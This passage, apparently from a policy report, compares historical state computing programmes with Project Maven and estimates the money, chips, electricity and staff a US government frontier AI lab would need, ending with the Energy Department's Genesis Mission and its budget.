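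DARPA had no laboratory of its own. It funded work at universities and companies, and hoped that companies would turn the results into products. For example, it gave Texas Instruments $6 million to fit a processor for AI programs onto one chip, on condition that the company spend $6 million of its own on software. DARPA had funded academic AI since the 1960s, so the state led industry in funding research. But companies were already selling expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists, and the new applications depended heavily on such systems.

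The vehicle was supposed to travel more than 30 miles on its own at speeds of almost 40 miles an hour. According to the Good Science Project, which studies how research is funded, its onboard computer needed to carry out at least ten billion instructions a second, when ordinary machines managed 30 or 40 million. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who planned the applications, asked vision researchers what they could achieve, found their answers too cautious and "added twenty percent". The Army saw no pressing need for a robotic vehicle and did not commit money to its early development. DARPA eventually cancelled the vehicle, although Carnegie Mellon University continued work on related research vehicles.

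The Pilot's Associate had a keener customer in the Air Force, which ran most of the project. DARPA awarded $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft and $13.2 million to Lockheed. Both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in bidding for a new fighter. In a 1988 demonstration, Lockheed's system diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, rewrote a mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of calculation. Everybody expected faster computers, so speed was a smaller problem than the software's inability to reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. The project ended without the system entering service on any aircraft.

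Battle Management worked, and by 1987 the fleet version had cut some planning tasks from fifteen hours to ninety minutes. Developers had installed it at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data that the nearby headquarters received, so naval officers could test each version and say what was wrong with it. Secrecy made the work harder because most of the Carnegie Mellon researchers on the related system for ships had no security clearance. They developed it on invented data and twice a year gave the Navy a new version to test.

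Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never produced machine intelligence because its parts did not connect. Expert systems and computer vision fell short of their goals, while speech recognition met or exceeded its own. DART, a logistics program, did so well in the 1991 Gulf War that some people thought it had repaid everything DARPA spent on AI. The programme's management also kept changing. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a plan, and Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985.

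By the late 1980s DARPA had given up on machine intelligence and was pursuing speed instead, mostly through massively parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors. It favoured two suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines, which together held about two-thirds of the commercial market for them. In 1993 congressional auditors criticised DARPA for neglecting software and for hardly buying from rival firms, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year. Developers still use the general idea, training AI models on thousands of processors at once.

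### Japan's Fifth Generation and Britain's Alvey programme

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the project that alarmed Congress. It set up a central institute in Tokyo and borrowed researchers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other electronics companies to build computers that drew logical inferences instead of doing arithmetic. Over ten years the government spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million.

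The researchers built parallel machines that could make more than 100 million inferences a second. But ordinary processors had improved so quickly that few customers had reason to buy specialised ones, and most programmers did not use the logic languages the machines ran. In 1992 the ministry gave the software away to anyone, including foreigners. Roland and Shiman credit the project with improving Japan's computing infrastructure but found that the American lead in AI and software grew during the same decade. The Japanese state had not been ahead of industry to begin with, and the one technical approach it chose failed.

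Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, which ran from 1983 to the late 1980s. The government put in about £200 million and companies about £150 million. A small directorate chose projects in chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and interface design, and teams of companies and universities carried them out. Participants generally kept the rights to the results they produced and licensed them to their partners.

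Ken Guy, Luke Georghiou and colleagues published the official evaluation of Alvey in 1991. They found that the teams had met many of their technical goals and that companies and universities had learned to work together, but that the programme had not made the British IT industry more competitive. Alvey paid only for research, so companies had to find the money to turn it into products. In 1990 Fujitsu, which had taken part in the Fifth Generation project, bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and an Alvey participant.

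### Project Maven

By 2017 the Pentagon was well behind industry in AI. Its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and companies had the best software for recognising objects in pictures. The Pentagon started Project Maven to bring that software into the military, with Google as an early partner. Thousands of Google's employees protested, and in 2018 the company withdrew.

The project continued after Google left. Palantir, which had early money from the CIA's venture fund In-Q-Tel, became the main contractor, and Toh and Mullins note that Microsoft and Amazon also took on work. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract above $1 billion. The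 2027 budget includes a request for more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to the system (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*).

Maven has delivered more than most of its predecessors. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using the system matched a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper. These figures don't measure how accurate the targeting was, and much of the evidence comes from the Pentagon and Palantir.

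The government has kept some of the work. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, was responsible for producing Maven's computer-vision models. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that the Smart System become a "program of record", a permanent item in the defence budget. This makes the funding more secure, but it also commits the government for longer to a platform it rents from Palantir.

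### How well the pattern holds

The table compares the programmes. The figures for today are rough conversions based on consumer prices.

| Programme | Who built it | Who owned the results | Cost at the time | Cost today | State ahead of industry at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Universities and companies on government sites | Government | $2 billion | $34 billion | Yes; no industry existed |
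| SAGE | MIT, IBM, RAND | Government owned the machines; MIT held a key patent | $8–12 billion (1964 money) | $85–130 billion | Yes, through MIT |
| NSA computing | Mostly companies | Agency owned the machines; companies reused the technology | Mostly secret; Lightning $25 million | Lightning $300 million | In its requirements |
| Strategic Computing | Universities and companies | Mostly the developers | $1 billion | $2.8 billion | As a funder of research |
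| Fifth Generation | Company researchers at a state-funded institute | Government, which gave the software away | $400 million | $1.2 billion | No |
| Alvey | Companies and universities | The developers | £350 million, part from industry | Over £1 billion | No |
| Project Maven | Palantir and others, with some government work | Palantir owns the main platform | Contract limit above $1 billion | About the same | No |

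Contractors did most of the building in all of these cases, but government staff built some other computers themselves. The Army's codebreakers built Abner. In Britain, engineers at the Post Office, then a government department, built the Colossus codebreaking computers in 1943 and 1944, and were ahead of any company at the time. State employees have built leading computers only when the field was young and a few dozen good engineers were enough.

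The state's control over the aims, the other half of the pattern, is weaker than it looks. DARPA set out to produce machine intelligence and changed its goal when that did not work. Alvey's directorate depended on companies to propose projects and pay part of the cost. Google's employees could not stop Maven, but they made the Pentagon find another contractor.

State ownership is not closely related to success either. The US government owned the atomic bomb and the Japanese government owned its inference machines, while Palantir owns the Maven Smart System. The programmes that produced something people used generally had a customer who wanted it from the start, such as the Navy at Pearl Harbor, whereas the Army's self-driving vehicle had no such customer. Having a customer was not always enough, since the Air Force badly wanted the Pilot's Associate but the technology wasn't good enough.

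### Comparing AI with the atomic bomb

In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which the Energy Department called AI "the next Manhattan Project". A congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for AI in 2024.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks talk of a Manhattan Project for AI is leading policy astray. Gibbons questions the comparison with nuclear weapons on command and control, on safety and on the idea of a Manhattan Project itself. Gibbons accepts that the comparison is a useful warning about giving one person so much responsibility, since a US president can order a nuclear strike alone and the heads of AI companies also make decisions that could affect millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does its damage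 directly, within about half an hour of launch, whereas a model does harm later, through people who misuse it after its release. Anyone can use and improve a publicly released AI product, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent. Gibbons also wants the government to have time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and a race leaves little time for that.

A state-run lab could avoid the problem of public release by keeping its model secret, which would make AI more like the atomic bomb. But it would then have no paying customers, so taxpayers would have to fund every new model.

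There is a reasonable case for comparing a government AI project to the Manhattan Project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons are to gather talent and fund research steadily, and that China is applying them better than the United States. Governments could also learn from how the Manhattan Project was organised. It brought rival companies and universities into one government-owned effort without making their staff civil servants, and it pursued several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. A government could try to run an AI project similarly, with today's labs as its contractors. But the argument for backing several approaches is weaker now because competing companies already do that with their own money.

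A rich state could fund an AI programme on roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project if its legislature agreed. If the United States spent the same share of GDP on AI as it did on the Manhattan Project in its peak year, it would spend about $125 billion a year. The same share of federal spending would be a little over $70 billion, because the wartime budget was much larger relative to the economy than today's.

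A government AI lab would also need secrecy, as the atomic bomb programme did, but it may be harder to keep. Spies passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which still had to make plutonium and build a weapon, whereas someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished model. Secrecy also slows the work, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers found when they could not see the Navy's data.

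Politicians mention the urgency of the American atomic bomb programme more than any other feature, but the history of that urgency should make them careful. The Americans feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In June 1942, however, Germany decided against an all-out effort after its experts estimated that a bomb would take three to four years (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The US Army took over the American programme that same year. The Americans' fear was reasonable given what they knew, but it was wrong. A government that thinks it is in an AI race could make the same mistake, although China's open-weight models at least show that China is a real competitor.

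The greatest difference is that companies already lead in AI. Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), a column by the historian Adam Tooze, traces AI to commercial search engines and advertising, and criticises the White House for linking the Genesis Mission, its AI programme for science, to the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the government could hire the leading nuclear physicists and take control of almost the whole field. Today it would have to compete with companies for staff, and it would need the companies' consent or legal powers to get their models.

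The other difference is that AI has a civilian market. The bomb had one legitimate buyer, so the government could decide how many to make and when to stop. Millions of people and businesses use AI models, and investors have put enormous sums into AI. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) repeats a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A government that took over AI development today would also have to decide what to do about the customers and investors.

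## What a government frontier lab would need in money, chips and people

If the United States spent the same share of GDP on AI as it did on the Manhattan Project at its peak, it would spend about $125 billion a year. A lab that did as much research as Anthropic would cost less than that, but still thousands of times more than the best-known training cost for a model, the $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for V3.

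### The price of one training run

Developers usually estimate the cost of a training run by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an hourly rent per chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about eight weeks, or 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Lu and colleagues list the Swiss public model Apertus-70B at about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 H200s. They give no price, but at the same $2 rate the run would cost about $12 million.

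V3 has almost ten times as many weights as Apertus, yet it needed fewer than half the chip-hours. A common rule of thumb explains most of the difference:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model trains on, and active weights are those it uses for any one token. V3 has 671 billion weights but only 37 billion are active, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. All 70 billion of Apertus's weights are active, and training it on about 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

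The leading companies spend far more on their final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the runs that produced its released models. They work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing, money and data behind AI.

Before the final run, developers also test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. An older Epoch AI estimate, which Lu and colleagues cite, put the compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The newer figures imply higher multiples, partly because they cover all of a company's spending on research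 compute, including basic research not tied to a particular model.

The hourly rent leaves out staff and data collection. It covers the building and electricity, but only for the hours of the run, and a lab needs its chips all year. Hardware also fails. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and engineers had to be ready to restart it.

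### The price of a whole lab

Anthropic's accounts are the best guide to what a frontier lab costs, because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its operating costs were therefore about $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year at that rate.

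That figure already includes most of the hardware, because Anthropic rents nearly all of it. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

A state would not need to pay for all of this. The quarter's costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without them, the annual figure falls to $62 billion. A state lab could also do without most of the compute that serves customers and much of the sales and marketing.

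Anthropic's costs in 2025 and in the second quarter of 2026 give two ways to estimate how the $62 billion divides. Epoch AI used press reports to divide the 2025 total of $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for research and training compute, $2.7 billion for compute for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. But Anthropic has grown so fast that the split may have changed. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts its compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 at $5.6 billion, or 53% of that quarter's costs. Anthropic's current split of compute between research and customers is not public, but OpenAI's was about even in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

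The table applies both methods to the $62 billion. The last column is an assumption about what a state lab would keep.

| Cost per year | Using Anthropic's 2025 split | Using its 2026 compute share, divided evenly | Part a state lab keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training compute | $26 billion | $16.5 billion | All |
| Compute for serving users | $17 billion | $16.5 billion | One fifth, for government users |
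| Staff and other costs | $19 billion | $29 billion | Two thirds |
| State lab's total | $42 billion | $39 billion | |

Both methods give about $40 billion a year. If the lab could manage with a third of the staff and other costs, the range would be $29 billion to $36 billion. As a rough check, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research, it would be $25 billion, close to the larger figure in the table.

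The estimate is for a lab that matched Anthropic in autumn 2026, and the cost of matching it is rising. Anthropic's own costs rose by 65% between the second and third quarters. Nolan attributes the company's loss mainly to renting compute at short notice, which costs much more than renting it under long contracts. A new state lab would also have to rent at short notice because it would have no long contracts.

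A lab that only followed the leaders could be much cheaper. MiniMax's total costs for the first nine months of 2025 were $314 million, and Z.ai's for six months were $312 million, so each was spending roughly half a billion dollars a year. Followers save money because they can see which ideas worked and skip many failed experiments, so a larger share of their research compute should go into final training runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and they consider three companies too few to show whether it holds generally.

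Followers also train their models on the outputs of the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A government lab would find it hard to do this openly against an American company's wishes. It could ask for a licence, but the company would then be helping to build a substitute for its own product.

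### What $40 billion means for a government

Spending $40 billion a year on one lab would put public computing research on a new scale. DARPA's budget is a little over $4 billion. The Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds ten national laboratories and some of the world's largest scientific computers, has about $8 billion. Either would become mainly an AI agency if it took on a frontier lab.

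The Pentagon could afford the lab, which would take less than 5% of its 2025 budget of about $850 billion. The lab would cost about 0.13% of GDP, while the Congressional Research Service put the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at 0.4% each in their peak years. But those projects had an end point, whereas a frontier lab has to pay for its next model as soon as it finishes the current one.

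Most other countries cannot afford this sum. It is close to South Korea's entire defence budget, and more than ten times the 4.7 trillion won that the country plans to put into its frontier project. These governments can realistically pay for a lab that trails the frontier, or share a lab with other countries.

### Chips and electricity

Governments used to own a large share of the world's most powerful AI computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the combined share of governments and universities fell below 20%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of all such capacity, but the direction is clear enough, since private capacity has grown much faster than any public programme.

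Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million of these, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, with wide margins of error. A state lab that wanted half of Anthropic's capacity, roughly the share that goes to research, would have needed about 600,000. Alps, the Swiss public supercomputer that trained Apertus, has 11,000 chips of a similar class, less than 2% of what the state lab would have needed. OpenAI's capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, and if Anthropic's grew at the same rate, the state lab would need about 2.4 million by the end of 2026.

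The chips a government lab would need already exist, but supply is tight. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), between 12 million and 16 million H100 equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped labs used less than half of them. The price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and companies have reserved capacity years ahead. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

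Buyers who need chips quickly may have to pay much more for them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from Elon Musk's xAI, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. At $2 an hour each, 300,000 chips would cost $5.3 billion a year. The second data centre explains some of the difference, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may also be paying a large premium. The president may be able to use the Defense Production Act to put the US government's orders first, an advantage other late buyers lack. That would leave someone else short of chips, probably the companies whose models the government already uses.

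Anthropic has also built software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so that it can use whatever is available. This took "years of significant investment", according to the company, which Forlini quotes. A new lab would have to either write similar software or rely on one kind of chip.

Electricity may take longer to arrange than chips. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Some analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, close to the output of six large nuclear reactors.

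In 2025, Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how large a US national project could get if money were not the limit. They assumed the United States would spend about $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP, which is close to the share NASA's whole budget took at the height of Apollo. By the end of 2027, they estimated, such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, using around 7 gigawatts of power.

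Private spending has since passed that sum. Companies' investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is more than 10 gigawatts of capacity. A national project could still carry out a larger single training run than any one company, because companies divide their capacity among many experiments and customers. But to do so by 2027, it would now have to take over capacity that companies have already booked.

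### Hiring the staff

The pay scale for most US civil servants stops just under $200,000 a year. Some agencies have special authority to pay a limited number of people more. AI companies pay senior researchers millions, and Lu and colleagues mention packages that rival those of professional athletes.

Shares are a large part of pay at private labs. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating margin was 15% excluding share-based pay and the donation charges, which implies that the company paid its staff about $1.1 billion in shares in one quarter. A state lab has no shares to give, so it would have to offer cash, which it could afford. A thousand researchers at $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, or 5% of the lab's budget. The obstacles are legal and political, since each researcher would earn five times the president's salary of $400,000.

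A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory can pay more than the civil service does, but the law limits how much of any one person's pay the government will reimburse. The limit was $646,000 for 2024, although agencies can make exceptions for some scientists and engineers. A GOCO lab could therefore pay about three times as much as the civil service, which would attract many good engineers but probably not people whom several companies are trying to hire. Congress could raise the limit for one lab, which would be one of the cheaper things a serious project would need.

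Clearances narrow the pool of candidates further. A top-secret clearance often takes many months, and with rare exceptions, only US citizens can get one. Many of the best researchers are foreign. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 38% of the top researchers working at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a lab that employed only people with clearances would still lose a large part of the field.

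The lab could reduce the problem by splitting the work. Pre-training uses mostly public data, so uncleared staff could do it, and a smaller cleared team could then adapt the model to classified data. But the uncleared staff would have access to the base model's weights, which would be among foreign spies' main targets. Private labs take that risk now, but a government that built its own lab for security might not accept it.

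### Lockwood's criticism and the replies

The most detailed attack on public AI plans is *A critique of the call for public AI* by Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who worked at a US national laboratory's computing centre before moving to Microsoft. Lockwood goes line by line through *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a report that the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in September 2024. The report argued that the US government should own cloud infrastructure, data and models, and regulate private AI companies like utilities.

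Lockwood's main objection is staffing. He says the "more affordable mission-driven staff" expected in the Vanderbilt report do not exist in AI. He thinks higher pay would not be enough either, because ambitious researchers would not stay in an organisation that moves by consensus and struggles to remove poor performers. He adds that the government has never shown it can run computers reliably enough for a very large training run. He would like to see one of its biggest machines fully train a trillion-parameter model, rather than run only the first few steps for a paper.

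He also asks what would happen when Congress fails to pass a budget. In the table above, research compute costs $16.5 billion to $26 billion a year, or about $45 million to $70 million a day. If the 43-day shutdown of 2025 had stopped such a lab, roughly $2 billion to $3 billion of compute would have been wasted. Congress can prevent this by granting money that does not expire at the end of the year, as it does for some construction projects, but it would have to give up some of its control over the lab.

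Lockwood is even more pessimistic in later notes. He thinks the government has missed its chance to lead in AI and will not catch up, because paying customers push companies harder than public researchers push a laboratory. He writes that a 50-megawatt site seems large to officials but is small for the industry. The roles he sees left for the government are trustworthiness and safety, AI for science, and traditional scientific computing. He thinks it should plan for its AI staff to leave for industry, and that it could share people with companies through sabbaticals and joint appointments.

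Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes a similar argument in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He was responding to the journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for a "public option" model to compete with private ones. Nighohossian expects legislators to fight over where the data centres go and to add conditions, such as union labour or American-made equipment. He thinks a government model would be obsolete before it was finished.

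Some of these arguments have held up badly. The Vanderbilt report warned that a contractor might withhold critical services over a disagreement with the government, and Lockwood asked when a major technology firm had ever done so. Google had already left Project Maven in 2018, and Anthropic refused two military uses in 2026. Apertus has since shown that a public institution can finish a large training run on a public machine, although its 70 billion parameters are far short of the trillion he asked for. Nighohossian's prediction may come true for a lab that aims for the frontier, but it is less convincing for one that follows behind it, because Z.ai and MiniMax have kept releasing useful models on budgets that a medium-sized state could afford.

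Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This suggests that a clear mission can make up for lower pay, at least for dozens of people who want to test models for dangers. A government frontier lab would need many more people, and they could do much the same work at a company.

Lockwood's own experience also suggests a way around his objection, since he was a contractor at the laboratory and his employer kept paying him during a shutdown. He complains that the Vanderbilt report ignores decades of success with contractor arrangements at the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. His arguments are stronger against a lab staffed by civil servants than against a GOCO lab with secure funding and freedom to set pay. Even that lab would have to compete with everyone else for chips and for its first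 few hundred experienced people.

### Adapting an open-weight model

A government that cannot afford a frontier lab can start from weights that someone else has published. The compute for this is cheap. Lu and colleagues report that Singapore's 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION model took 12,800 chip-hours on H200s and 63,360 on H100s, which covered further training on 200 billion tokens and fine-tuning on almost 17 million examples. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $150,000, roughly an eightieth of the cost of training Apertus.

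Reinforcement learning costs more but is still affordable. MiniMax spent about $530,000 on this stage for its M1 model, using 512 chips for three weeks.

People and hosting cost more than the training. A team of 100 at an average of $300,000 would cost $30 million a year. Renting 1,000 chips all year at $2 an hour to run the model for officials would add $17.5 million. With some retraining, a government could have a capable model under its own control for about $50 million a year, around an eight-hundredth of the frontier lab's price, though serving millions of users would cost more.

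A government that adapts an open-weight model is likely to be six months to a year behind the best commercial model by the time officials can use its version. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was at most a few months behind the best public models. The government then has to adapt the model and check it for security, which took months even for the military version of ChatGPT. This estimate is for general ability, and the adapted model may be better than commercial ones on tasks for which the government has its own data, such as those in a neglected language.

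The lag also depends on choices that have little to do with technology. Singapore cut SEA-LION from 70 billion parameters in its third version to 27 billion in its fourth because users in the region found large models too expensive to run. American agencies would object to starting from a Chinese model on security grounds, so they would have to accept a weaker base.

Lu and colleagues think small projects like this also benefit a government by giving it staff and experience to build on if it later decides to train a model from scratch. That seems right for a first model of modest size, but a small project would not prepare anyone to run hundreds of thousands of chips.

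### Whether AI researchers would help a late entrant

AI systems can now do part of AI research, including writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If they could do most of it, a government's staff shortage would matter much less, because the government could buy chips to run these systems instead of hiring researchers at salaries above the president's.

The companies are also counting on AI to improve the next AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who read the whole of Anthropic's filing, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" in this way, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company has an interest in telling investors a story of rapid growth, but Anthropic would hardly say its survival depends on this if it thought success was unlikely.

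A late entrant's ability to catch up depends on which models it can use for research. In a hypothetical example, a leading lab's own AI doubles its pace of progress, while a government using older open-weight models speeds up by 50%. After a year, the lab has made two years' progress and the government eighteen months', so the government is six months further behind. If the government had the same tools as the lab, the gap would stay the same or might even shrink, because copying a known result takes fewer experiments than finding it.

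The government could rent the leading models for this purpose, but the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones. The government might negotiate an exception or use its legal powers to get one. Even then, the companies could keep their best research models to themselves for some months before selling them, and that delay would matter more as research got faster.

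Automated research would also increase the need for chips. Most research compute already goes to experiments, and software that generates more experiments would need more chips to run them, in addition to the chips it runs on. A rich state might welcome this, since it can buy chips more easily than it can recruit staff. A smaller state would face a shortage of compute instead of a shortage of staff, and would be even less likely to solve it alone.

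## What US government laboratories build now

US government laboratories train AI models, but the publicly known ones either serve a branch of science, such as weather forecasting, or are far smaller than the leading commercial models. For general work like writing and programming, the laboratories and the military use models that others trained. The Genesis Mission, the main federal programme for AI in science, divides the work the same way.

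### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order puts the Energy Department in charge of using AI to speed up scientific discovery. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. Its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

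The order requires the energy secretary to set up an American Science and Security Platform, which will give researchers access to supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories in one secure system. A materials scientist might train a model on decades of measurements, have an AI agent propose new alloys, simulate them on a supercomputer and send the best ones to a robotic laboratory for testing.

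The department's 17 national laboratories already have most of the pieces. In November 2025 three of them had the world's three fastest supercomputers, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). These were El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. The laboratories also hold results from decades of publicly funded experiments and simulations. AI companies lack much of this data, which gives the government one of its few advantages over them.

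The order gave the secretary 90 days to list the available computers and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. The department was to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem by day 270 (21 August 2026). The order itself provided no funding.

### Whether Genesis trains general models

The order calls for "scientific foundation models" and "domain-specific foundation models". A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. These would be trained on data from a field such as chemistry or fusion. The order does not mention a general-purpose model.

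The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* mentions money from the 2025 tax and spending act to develop "state-of-the-art self-improving AI models". The department is working with private partners on these models, which are for scientific research. The act provided $150 million for this work and for preparing the laboratories' data, enough to run the $40-billion-a-year frontier lab for about a day and a half.

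The laboratories turn to companies for general-purpose models. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among them, along with the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Such memorandums are usually non-binding statements of intent, and the announcement gave no sums. FedScoop quoted OpenAI as wanting to "enable more researchers to use frontier AI models" at the laboratories. Google offered all 17 laboratories its AI co-scientist, a research assistant built on Gemini, and Anthropic promised access to Claude and help from its engineers.

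Ten weeks later, Trump banned Anthropic's technology from federal agencies. Any laboratory that had built its research around Claude would then have faced the same problem as the Pentagon.

Genesis therefore trains science models and gives laboratories access to company models for everything else. The government may not own all the science models, because the order leaves ownership and licensing to policies the secretary must write.

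The work so far consists of many separate research projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 in the first year. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026).

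### The budget

For 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run Genesis and pay for several new AI supercomputers. The table shows how much of the Energy Department's AI budget depended on that request, in rounded millions of dollars.

| Part of the department | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI and Quantum office | – | – | 1,200 |
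| Office of Science | 274 | 373 | 370 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 176 | 283 | 225 |
| Other offices | 319 | 234 | 174 |
| Total | 769 | 889 | 1,969 |

The total would more than double, but without the new office it would fall by 13%.

The House Appropriations Committee left the new office out of its bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) explains that the White House wanted to fund the office with unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law. The House Science Committee describes the $1.2 billion as money moved from the Office of Science, whose budget request was $1.1 billion below its 2026 budget. The Research Service identifies the source of the money more specifically, but under either account the new office would have grown while the Office of Science shrank.

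The House bill restored the Office of Science's budget, giving it $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the White House had requested. The House Appropriations Committee said this included more support for AI and for Genesis, but its summary listed no separate amount for Genesis. According to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, the committee backed Genesis but wanted more detail on the programme's costs.

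Congress as a whole has not rejected the $1.2 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its 2027 bills on 16 November, more than six weeks into the budget year, and the two chambers still had to settle the final amounts.

News reports often give a much larger figure for Genesis, $5 billion. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, notes that several federal agencies are contributing, so the figure is not comparable with the Energy Department's request. The figure also doesn't show how much of the money is new. Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, but scientists' worries were understandable given the 2027 request.

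### Computers that companies pay for

Companies' largest contribution is hardware. In October 2025 the department announced two machines for Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. It also announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. A department official told Reuters that the companies in the AMD deal would supply the machines and the capital, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power.

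A Blackwell chip does about 2.3 times as many calculations a second as an H100, so Solstice would equal roughly 230,000 H100s, more than a third of the 600,000 that a state lab would have needed to match Anthropic's research capacity at the end of 2025. Even Equinox would have almost five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. The department could host enough hardware to train a respectable general model, though not one at the frontier. To do so, it would have to take the machines away from other scientists for weeks or months and get the agreement of the companies that paid for them.

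### Models the laboratories have trained

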